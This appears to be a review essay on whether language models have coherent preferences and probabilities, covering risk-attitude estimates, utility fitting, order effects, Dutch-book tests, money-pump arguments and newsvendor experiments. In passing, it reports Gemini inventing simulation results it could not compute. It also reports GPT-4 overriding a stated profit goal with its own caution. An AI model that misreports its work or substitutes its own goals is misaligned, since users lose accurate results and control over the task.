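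Wording can matter just as much. Putting the same figures into a compact list lowered Ministral's β from 0.0114 to 0.0043 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.0091 to 0.0002. A third version, in neutral sentences, gave 0.0043 and 0.0058. On the example menu, either change would move both models from leaning towards A to leaning towards B. The estimates for Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 changed much less. For the less stable models, the estimate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it is hard to call it the model's own attitude.

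The formula is also only an approximation. With Ministral's β, it gives a 60 per cent return a lower value than a 40 per cent one. For the open-weight models, the fitted function explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in score gaps on menus chosen to make the estimates precise, but only 48 to 71 per cent on randomly drawn menus.

In a check on four small conversational models, asking for an explanation before the choice increased the average effect of position in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of being listed first rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in score units, enough for the first-listed asset to win 93 per cent of choices between equally good assets. These models were prompted to reason, and none was a leading reasoning model of the kind that resisted order effects in the two-option gambles.

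### Installing a chosen risk attitude

If a model's default attitude does not suit a user, a developer can try to replace it. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task. They picked a target value β* and calculated the score gap that a chooser with that attitude should show on each menu:

target gap = κ · (difference in μ − β* · difference in σ² + μ²).

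Here κ is the number of score units per unit of utility. Training then adjusted the model's weights to bring its gap closer to the target. Further penalties discouraged the model from favouring a letter or changing the odds when a worse third asset appeared.

| | Before training | Target 0.0001 | Target 0.0045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated β on new menus | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
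| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The results are very close to the targets. Both targets fall just outside the 95 per cent confidence intervals implied by the paper's own standard errors, although the paper says they lie within them. The difference hardly matters in practice. On the example menu, the first version would choose B more than 99 per cent of the time and the second about 77 per cent, up from 47 per cent before training.

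Consistency did not improve in every respect. The version trained towards 0.0045 became more sensitive to an irrelevant third asset, and 5 of its 120 transitivity tests produced a cycle. Models trained without the extra penalties had reached the same risk attitudes but scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on irrelevant alternatives. A developer therefore has to train for stability as well as for the desired preference. The training and test menus both concerned portfolios, so the experiment does not show whether the new attitude would carry over to other tasks, such as setting a price.

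### Utilities for any outcome

Portfolios have only two relevant features, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to fit utilities to outcomes of almost any kind. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and with the options in both orders.

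They assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one reply to the next along a normal curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance of picking x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below v. This is another random utility model, with normal errors in place of Gumbel ones and a separate amount of noise for each outcome. Starting from a random set of pairs, a program fitted the means and variances, then asked about new pairs that looked close or that involved outcomes it had rarely compared. It repeated this several times.

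The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, whereas random answers would form one in a quarter of them.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested expected utility by including lotteries among the outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and nothing has 0, the lottery should have a utility of 0.5. They also tested events without stated odds. The utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, for example, should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. In both tests, the gap between the utility of the lottery or event and the weighted average was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the events without stated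 odds, the gap's correlation with MMLU score was −0.68.

This evidence tests expected utility more directly than the portfolio menus do, but the result depends on the noise assumed in the model's choices. Choices between sure outcomes show only how a model ranks them, so the distances between utilities have to be estimated from how often it picks each option. If those estimates are wrong, a model that follows expected utility perfectly could still fail the test.

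Mazeika and colleagues also changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger Llama model played six citizens for each question. The smaller model's agreement with the majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

### Order effects: ties or distorted preferences

All these estimates average over the two orders, but a user normally sees only one. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, show how much the order can matter. They asked models which of two colours was better for a child's room, using pairs from four quality tiers. The table gives the percentage of replies that picked the first colour at temperature 1.

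| Model | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini also did this with job applications, always choosing the first of two excellent CVs and the second of two weak ones. These rates overstate how often order affects ordinary choices, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option.

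Mazeika and colleagues had already responded to this kind of objection, arguing that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking A or always picking B. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Counting same-letter answers as 50–50 preferences also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

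Yin and colleagues reply that a position effect can hide a real preference. In their example, option a has a utility of 5, option b has 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the first option, so a and b look equally good. Random noise makes the difference visible. If these numbers were token scores, softmax at temperature 1 would choose b 52.5 per cent of the time over the two orders. The researchers collected 600 replies for each of twelve combinations of model and colour tier, and found a statistically significant preference in eight. For CVs, they found a significant preference in five of twelve cases.

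The portfolio results fit both accounts, since position decided the choice only when the options were fairly close. The hidden preferences were also weak. Even in one of the clearer CV cases, a model picked one candidate only 1.5 times as often as the other. Judged by the model's preferences, little is lost if order settles such a choice, though it may matter more to the rejected candidate. Ten replies in each order would be too few to detect most of these preferences.

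### One noisy ranking or several

Even with order fixed, a single utility function may not be enough to predict a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles: if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices.

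Any single utility function with the same independent noise for every option satisfies this condition. The models violated it more than chance would explain, even within a single wording and order. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

The statistical test does not quite rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Their model gives each outcome its own variance, so if option C has a very high variance, A can beat C less reliably than it beats B. It is harder to explain a cycle of majorities, such as the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because under this model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

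Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each transitive. On the moral dilemmas, the best fit for GPT-OSS 20B used the equivalent of 3.9 equally common rankings, while the best fit for Gemma 4 31B used only one. Competing values cannot fully explain these results, because the best fit for OLMo 3 7B used the equivalent of 4.9 rankings on comparisons of American cities' populations. Those comparisons are factual, and the model's answers may reflect gaps in its knowledge.

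## Betting against a model's forecasts for a sure profit

Answers about facts can contradict one another just as preferences can. When the answers are probabilities, a natural measure of how badly they conflict is the profit someone could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probability judgements often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turned the betting idea into a systematic test and ran it on 15 models' forecasts of stock returns.

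The study used 100 stock-days, each one stock on one trading day between August and December 2025. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but usually not the company's name. It then stated the probability that the next day's return, on the same scale, would fall within a given range. The four basic ranges were below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. In the standard version, every question started a new conversation, to imitate separate users asking related questions. About 95 per cent of the study's 365,100 forecasts came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

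### The largest guaranteed profit

Treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor may buy tickets or sell them at that price, in any fraction. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the number of tickets bought, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens under outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The bettor's profit under outcome j is then Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), and a computer looks for the bets that make the worst case as good as possible:

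maximise g, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ g for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly and quickly. The last condition limits the total stake to one ticket, because a bettor could otherwise multiply a sure profit without limit. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a sure profit is possible if and only if no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

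In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two parts add up to only 0.7833, so the bettor buys the parts and sells the whole, a third of a ticket each:

| Bet | Paid or received now | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
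| Buy ⅓ ticket on −1 to 0 | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy ⅓ ticket on 0 to 1 | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell ⅓ ticket on −1 to 1 | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments cancel in every case, and the bettor keeps 0.0111 per unit staked. The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being consistent. Raising the first two forecasts and lowering the third by 0.0111 each makes them consistent, and changes that are all smaller than 0.0111 would not.

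Nobody could have earned this money, because the models never offered to trade and a real dealer would buy at a lower price than they sell at. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates an older result that such a dealer avoids a sure loss if and only if some consistent set of probabilities fits between the buying and selling prices. In the example, a dealer who bought 1.2 cents below the model's figures and sold 1.2 cents above them would avoid a sure loss. The "profit" can therefore be read as the smallest margin that a dealer would need for this protection when setting prices from the model's forecasts.

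The guaranteed profit also does not measure how accurate the forecasts are. A forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow would be coherent. The measure depends on which questions are asked, because adding an event can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

### Coherence and accuracy in 15 models

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model. Betting against it earned an average sure profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, the same as betting against a model whose probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1.004. The profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days and below 0.001 on 52. Rounding can't explain the average, since the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

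The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 0.1994, about a hundred times as much. That is equivalent to giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1.40. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Accuracy varied far less than coherence, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

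Arithmetic explains part of the contrast. Extending a known theorem, Dragonevskiy shows that moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent ones improves the Brier score whatever happens. For the three forecasts in the example, the total squared error falls by about 0.0004 in every outcome. This gain grows with the square of the gap, so a small inconsistency reduces accuracy very little. Next-day stock returns are also very hard to predict, so even a good forecaster can outperform others only slightly.

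### Linked events, headlines and a phone battery

Andrews and Sarkar varied the questions and prompts only for GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. Other models may react differently to these changes.

The model's forecasts were less coherent when questions linked two stocks. Adding 16 questions about joint outcomes, such as both returns falling below −1, raised the average profit by 0.0024, which was more than the model's total score in the standard test. Adding questions can never lower this profit, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions. In the linked sets, four joint events covered every way one single-stock event could happen, so their probabilities had to sum to its probability. In the other sets, the four joint events belonged to different single-stock events. The linked sets produced 0.0010 more profit, and a similar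 comparison across two days gave 0.0021. But a linked set has one more equation to satisfy, so a forecaster whose errors were the same size in both kinds of set would also tend to do worse on the linked ones.

The prompt mattered even when the 14 events stayed the same:

| Change to the prompt | Guaranteed profit |
| --- | --- |
| Adds the number of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Tells the model to count them, start from the proportions and then use its judgement | Much higher |
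| Names the company | Somewhat higher |
| Names the company and adds a news headline | Much higher |
| Asks about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Asks about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Asks about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

The first two changes point to calculation errors. Both direct the model to the same frequencies, but the forecasts became more coherent when the prompt supplied the counts and less coherent when the model had to count in each conversation. The final step, "use your judgement", may also have added inconsistency, because the model could adjust the proportions differently for each event.

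Random variation explains little of the incoherence. In the standard test, 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions, and averaging the five answers made them only modestly more coherent.

Irrelevant remarks from the user could raise the profit tenfold. The biggest increases came when the user expressed optimism about the stock or mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Mentioning a phone battery at 70 per cent or having had coffee that morning also had a significant effect. A slight pull towards an anchor would be enough to produce a tenfold increase. Suppose a model would give an event and its opposite 50 per cent each, but moves both a tenth of the way towards 70. Both probabilities become 52 per cent, and the guaranteed profit is 0.02, about ten times the model's usual score.

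The gut-feeling remark tests coherence less clearly than the others. In one conversation the user suggests that the event is 70 per cent likely, and in another that its opposite is. A model that gives the user's opinion some weight may therefore have reason to answer differently. The mention of the phone battery gives the model no information about the event, so it cannot justify different answers.

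### Why expected utility needs coherent probabilities

An option's expected utility must not depend on how the chooser divides up the outcomes. Consider a ticket that pays $100 if the return falls between −1 and 1. With the three forecasts from the example, its expected value is $81.67 if the chooser uses the probability of the whole range, and $78.33 if the chooser adds the probabilities of the two halves. At a price of $80, a risk-neutral chooser would buy the ticket after the first calculation and refuse it after the second. Changing the utility function cannot fix this inconsistency, because the ticket pays the same money under either description.

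Coherent forecasts don't help, however, if the model bases its decisions on something else. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and then, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. They reasoned that if the stated probability captures everything the model believes about the patient, then among patients with the same stated probability, those who have the condition should be no more likely to get a positive diagnosis than those who don't. A higher rate would mean the decision used information that the stated probability left out. The test works for any utility function and allows for random errors and distorted decision weights. Andrews reports that Yamin and colleagues found violations, so a user who puts a model's stated probabilities into an expected utility formula may not reproduce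 the model's decision.

### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is unavoidable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must be open to exploitation. The argument has four premises:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible reply, then outputs the likeliest one or draws one at random.
2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities reflect a single view of the world. The chance of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the chance of "no" to "Is A not true?", for example.
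3. The model is uncertain about likelihoods and preferences, and gives even its best hypothesis a probability below one half.
4. The model answers each question in a new conversation.

Suppose that A and B cannot both happen, and that the model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about their chances.

| Model's confidence in the hypothesis | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
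| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every row is coherent. If the model always gives its most likely reply, it puts A at 30 per cent and B at 40 per cent, as in the top row. But it puts "A or B" at 30 per cent, because the other two rows both give that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. A bettor can sell the model tickets that pay $100 on A and on B, for $30 and $40, and buy one that pays $100 on "A or B" for $30. The bettor makes $40 whatever happens, which is a profit of 0.133 per unit staked on Andrews and Sarkar's scale.

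A person with the same doubts could average the rows to get consistent figures of 21 per cent for A, 25 for B and 46 for "A or B". Goldstein's point is that choosing the most probable *statement* about a likelihood is different from working out the likelihood.

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. A model that divides its confidence among several transitive rankings can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, like the chooser in the transitivity tests who draws one of several rankings at random. If the model always gives its most likely answer, a money pump can exploit this cycle. Drawing answers at random is worse, because each answer may come from a different ranking.

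These examples show that a next-word predictor can be exploitable, but not that every one is. The model's uncertainty has to be spread over hypotheses that conflict in the right way, which may be uncommon. Song and colleagues, for example, found almost no cycles among their Llama models' majority choices.

The premise about uncertainty is also doubtful. A model could do the averaging internally and then reply "21 per cent" almost every time. Goldstein replies that training on varied text rewards spread-out predictions, and that standard training methods penalise extreme ones. GPT-OSS-120B does not fit this description. If its most likely answer to a question had a probability of at most one half, five repetitions would all agree no more than about 6 per cent of the time, yet they agreed for 95 per cent of its answers. Its forecasts were still incoherent, so the incoherence must have come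 from stable answers that contradicted one another. The model therefore lacked the single view of the world that Goldstein grants it for the sake of argument.

Dragonevskiy blames the training objective instead. Suppose that half of a model's training text comes from people who assert a claim and half from people who deny it, and that the two groups write in slightly different styles. A perfect predictor of this text might give the claim a probability of 60 per cent when the question is in one style and 40 per cent when it is in the other. A bettor could then buy a ticket from the model for 40 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, and sell it back for 60 cents, making a certain profit of 20 cents. More data would not remove the inconsistency, because the model is already predicting the text correctly. But this argument applies to a model trained only to predict text, and developers can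 add other kinds of training.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) traces a similar vulnerability to how models handle the word "not". A model can assign a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to less than one.

### Reasoning, tools and memory

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report an experiment in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that bears directly on the fourth premise. They gave 30 scenarios about future events to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older, non-reasoning Qwen2.5 32B. Ten scenarios covered an event and its opposite, ten covered a series of increasingly strict thresholds, and ten described one event in two wordings.

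When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half the scenarios of nearly every type allowed a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a profit), even for the two reasoning models. Gemini put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 at 35 per cent and the chance of neither at 88 per cent. It also gave Russia an 80 per cent chance of controlling at least 75 per cent of the Donbass, but only a 60 per cent chance of controlling at least 70 per cent of it.

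When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, the share of exploitable scenarios fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and about 3 per cent for Gemma. The models could evidently apply the rules of probability when the conversation included their earlier answers.

The rates for separate conversations probably overstate the problem somewhat, because Filbry and colleagues counted every discrepancy, however small, and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. At least one pair of wordings also differed slightly in meaning, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

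Written reasoning alone therefore doesn't make open-ended forecasts coherent, but it works much better when the model can calculate the answer. In another experiment, the models had to identify a fictional protein from measurements, using probability distributions given in the prompt. In one case, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 96.7 and 3.3 per cent. Gemma gave 64.3 and 35.7 per cent without reasoning, but got both figures right with it. Answers calculated correctly from the same information are consistent even if the model gives them in separate conversations, so the architecture does not rule out coherence.

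Some versions of the protein task were too complicated for an exact formula. Gemini correctly identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, so it produced made-up results. It gave one protein a probability of 84.7 per cent when the correct figure was about 26 per cent. With access to Python, it wrote and ran the simulation and got 26.6 per cent.

Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, and suggests treating each conversation as a separate agent. Each agent then avoids a sure loss, but the person who deploys the model may not. In the example with three hypotheses, a model that starts with A and B will give them 30 and 40 per cent, and can then correctly give "A or B" 70. In another conversation that starts with "A or B", it will give 30. Someone with access to both conversations can buy a bet on "A or B" at 30 and sell it at 70. Filbry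 and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs across conversations.

Memory can also stop a money pump. Goldstein compares a model that sees its earlier trades to a "resolute" chooser, who sticks to a plan despite later preferences. After choosing A over B and B over C, such a chooser refuses to trade A for C, even though it prefers C. It therefore loses no money, although its preferences are still cyclic.

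### Does every violation risk a sure loss?

From such arguments, AI safety researchers have often drawn the broader conclusion that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility. They argue that an agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy it could have followed would leave it better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. They also argue that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.

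The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first step. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. De Finetti's theorem is about sure losses, but it restricts only probabilities. Rabinowicz, a philosopher who studies these arguments, likewise says that Dutch books support the probability axioms, while money pumps support the rule against cyclic preferences.

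Thornley's main example is completeness. Suppose a firm cannot rank a cheap supplier against a reliable one, and still could not if the cheap supplier took another $100 off its price. The firm is not indifferent, because if it found the two equally good, any discount would make it prefer the cheap supplier. It might switch from the cheap supplier to the reliable one, then switch back on terms that are $100 worse. Neither switch goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a worse contract than it started with.

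The firm can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley argues that an agent following this rule never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can plan ahead. An agent can then have incomplete preferences, and so fail to maximise expected utility, without following a dominated strategy. But the agent must remember earlier offers, and a language model that answers each question in a new conversation cannot do so.

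*Incoherent Values?* looks for a related pattern in language models, in which a model prefers an improved version of A to A, chooses A over B, and chooses B over the improved A. A model that cannot rank A and B may produce this cycle by picking arbitrarily when the prompt forces a choice, without having three strict preferences.

Critics have replied to Thornley in several ways, including with a short proof of a narrower theorem. If an agent can name a price for exchanging any situation for any other, and no series of exchanges can return it to where it started at a net cost, then its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley accepts the proof but notes that acyclic preferences are a much weaker requirement than expected utility maximization. The proof also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every exchange.

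The same critic argued that plain-English summaries of theorems always omit some conditions, and that the intended claim was about agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. On that reading, the two sides agree on most of the mathematics, and they also agree that completeness needs a separate defence.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) offers a money-pump argument for completeness and for each of the other axioms, although the argument for continuity only comes close to being a money pump. Gustafsson also rejects the idea that an agent can rationally escape exploitation by sticking to a plan. Thornley answers that the arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, and that the argument for completeness never forces the agent into the bad trade.

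None of this affects Andrews and Sarkar's measure, which relies only on de Finetti's theorem about probabilities. But a model that scores zero on it could still have incomplete preferences or violate independence.

### Training for coherence without correct answers

The linear program needs no information about what actually happened. Andrews and Sarkar could therefore test GPT-OSS-120B on returns two, five and ten years ahead, where its average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008. Andrews proposes using the same calculation in training:

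1. Generate events whose logical relationships are known, and describe each in several ways.
2. Ask the model for their probabilities, giving it the same role throughout, such as a weather forecaster.
3. Compute the largest guaranteed profit and penalise the model by that amount.

The penalty is zero only when the answers are fully consistent, and it changes smoothly enough to be used in training. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for questions on which the first is likely to give inconsistent answers. Similar penalties could apply to purchases that violate GARP and to portfolio choices that don't fit any single combination of probabilities and a concave utility function.

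Coherence alone is a poor target, as Andrews acknowledges, because a model can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Dragonevskiy's experiments show how this can happen. Before training, a bettor could win up to 0.15 per unit staked from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by betting on rephrased or negated claims. Training one model against an opponent that looked for the most profitable bets cut the profit on negations by a factor of about a hundred, but in half the runs the model's answers became uninformative. Also rewarding calibration (stated probabilities that match how often things turn out true) prevented this without reducing accuracy on the task.

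The method worked only partly on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's measured incoherence fell almost to zero, but its forecasts for most claims became nearly certain, and the training did not reduce its factual errors.

Rewarding accuracy may also improve coherence. Andrews notes that in 2025 Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and that its forecasts became harder to exploit even though the training did not target consistency.

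In 2025, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper constructed both Dutch books and money pumps against language models. According to Andrews, they reduced the violations by processing the models' outputs afterwards, without changing the models. A simple correction of this type would replace 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 with the nearest consistent figures. It can only work if the software has all the related answers at once and information on how the events are connected. A service that answers three users in separate conversations has neither, unless it keeps a shared record of its answers.

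## Setting prices and stock levels

A shop needs forecasts to decide how much to order and what to charge. These decisions are a good test for language models because the owner usually wants profit and a formula sometimes gives the best answer. If a researcher has told the model to maximise profit, a bad order can't be explained as a difference in preferences.

### The newsvendor problem

In the newsvendor problem, a newspaper seller has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold copies are worthless by evening, and customers who find none left buy elsewhere.

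Let p be the selling price, c the cost of a unit and D the demand. The q-th unit sells only if at least q customers come, so it brings in p · P(D ≥ q) on average. It is worth ordering as long as

p · P(D ≥ q) ≥ c.

At the best order q* the two sides are about equal, which can be rearranged as

P(D ≤ q*) = (p − c) / p.

The right-hand side is the critical ratio, the share of the price that is profit. Suppose the price is 12 and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. If a unit costs 3, the critical ratio is 0.75 and the best order is about 225. If it costs 9, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is about 75. The smaller order is best even though the seller will run out on about three days in four, because an unsold unit loses 9 and a missed sale loses only 3.

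With these numbers, an order of q units sells q(601 − q)/600 units on average, so the expected profit is

q(601 − q)/50 − c · q.

### Orders that lose money on average

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They told the models the price, the cost and the range of demand, and asked them to maximise profit. Each game lasted 15 rounds, and the models received a report on demand and profit after each round. The human figures come from an experiment published in 2000 that used the same numbers. The profit columns use the formula above and assume that the seller places the average order every round.

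| | Order at cost 3 | Expected profit | Order at cost 9 | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 980 | 175 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −60 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 896 | 158 | −24 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 45 |

The mistakes lose little money at a cost of 3, where GPT-4 gives up less than 4 per cent of the possible profit. At a cost of 9, all three models order so much that they would make more money by ordering nothing. GPT-4 reduces its order by only seven units when the cost triples.

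The usual explanation for people's orders is anchoring, in which a number seen early pulls later estimates towards it. People start from the average demand of about 150 and adjust too little. Liu and colleagues explain the models' orders in the same way, but at a cost of 9 every model ordered more than 150, which is further from the best order than the anchor itself. The models' explanations often mention "balance" between having too much stock and too little, and aiming for that balance would produce similar orders whatever the cost.

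A steady attitude to risk cannot explain both columns either. An extra unit earns money only on days when everything else has sold, and those are already the seller's best days. A risk-averse seller therefore orders less than the formula gives at either cost, and a risk-seeking seller orders more. A utility function with an odd enough shape might still fit, so the average orders do not prove an axiom violation. Calculation error is the better description because the prompt stated the goal.

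The changes in orders from round to round are more suspicious, because demand is independent from day to day and yesterday's sales give no reason to change the order. After their largest misses, people mostly left their orders unchanged, while GPT-4o moved its order towards the previous day's demand in 83 or 100 per cent of such cases, depending on which cost came first. In one round at cost 9, it ordered 230 units after high demand.

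This measure somewhat exaggerates the effect, because an order that was high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, which counts as a move towards demand if demand was also below the earlier order. But chance alone would not produce rates near 100 per cent. A seller who keeps changing the order while the options and odds stay the same has no stable ranking of the possible orders, unless past profits have changed the seller's appetite for risk.

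### Supplying the formula

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added the critical-ratio formula to the prompt. They report how each model's error changed over the rounds, but not the orders themselves. GPT-4o's error hardly changed at cost 3, so it could have been right from the start or kept repeating the same mistake. GPT-4's error at cost 9 grew by about 1.2 units per round.

Liu and colleagues quote a reply from the low-margin condition in which GPT-4 wrote that the formula suggested 225, "but I adjust to 210 to mitigate surplus risk". In that condition the formula gives 75, and an order of 210 loses 248 on average. Either the quotation belongs to the other condition, where the cost was 3, or GPT-4 used the wrong ratio. If the cost was 3, the arithmetic was right and the adjustment reduced the expected profit of 1,017 by only about 5. GPT-4 would then have added caution as a second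 goal to the one in the prompt.

A third experiment raised demand to between 901 and 1,200. No order in that range can lose money, since 1,200 units at 9 each cost 10,800 and even the minimum of 901 sales brings in 10,812.

| Model | Order at cost 3 (best 1,125) | Order at cost 9 (best 975) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1,112 | 980 |
| GPT-4o | 1,126 | 976 |
| Llama 8B | 1,002 | 1,001 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that risk aversion does not cause the bias, because the bias persists without risk. This holds for Llama, which fell 123 units short at cost 3, compared with 77 in the first experiment. One of its replies miscalculated a ratio as 0.25 instead of 0.75. But GPT-4's errors shrank from 43 and 100 units to 13 and 5, and GPT-4o's nearly disappeared.

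The experiment cannot show why, because the prompt also contained the formula, so two things changed at once. Profits also still varied with demand, so the risk remained. The simplest reading is that GPT-4o could apply the formula but did not derive it unaided. Liu and colleagues instead propose a "paradox of intelligence", in which GPT-4's more elaborate reasoning leads it into errors. Results from three old models are weak evidence for that, especially since GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4 at cost 3 when neither had the formula.

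### Profit and loss frames in AIM-Bench

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2025) tested five models on the newsvendor problem and several larger inventory tasks. Some prompts asked the model to maximise expected profit, and others asked it to minimise the shortfall from the profit it could have made by knowing demand in advance. These goals are equivalent because that ideal profit does not depend on how much the model orders, so a model that satisfies invariance should order the same amount under both.

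Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the loss frame reversed the models' attitude to risk. This fits the earlier evidence that wording has less influence when a calculation can settle the choice.

They measured anchoring by writing the order as

q = μ + α′(q* − μ),

where μ is average demand. A seller with α′ = 1 places the best order, and one with α′ = 0 orders the average demand. For GPT-4 in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, α′ works out at 0.43 when a unit costs 3 and −0.33 when it costs 9. In AIM-Bench, only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite overcame the ordering bias.

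Even these two did poorly in the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next. Small changes in consumer demand tend to become larger swings in orders further up the chain. Some of this amplification can be rational, because a firm that sees only its customer's orders has to guess the reasons for them. So a large swing is weaker evidence of a mistake than a bad newsvendor order.

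### A monopolist finds its price

Prices are harder to test than orders, because the best one depends on how customers respond and the seller may have to discover that by trial. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave this task to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The model was the only seller. It saw the results of its past prices but not the demand function, under which the share of customers who buy at price P is

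exp((2 − P)/0.25) / (1 + exp((2 − P)/0.25)).

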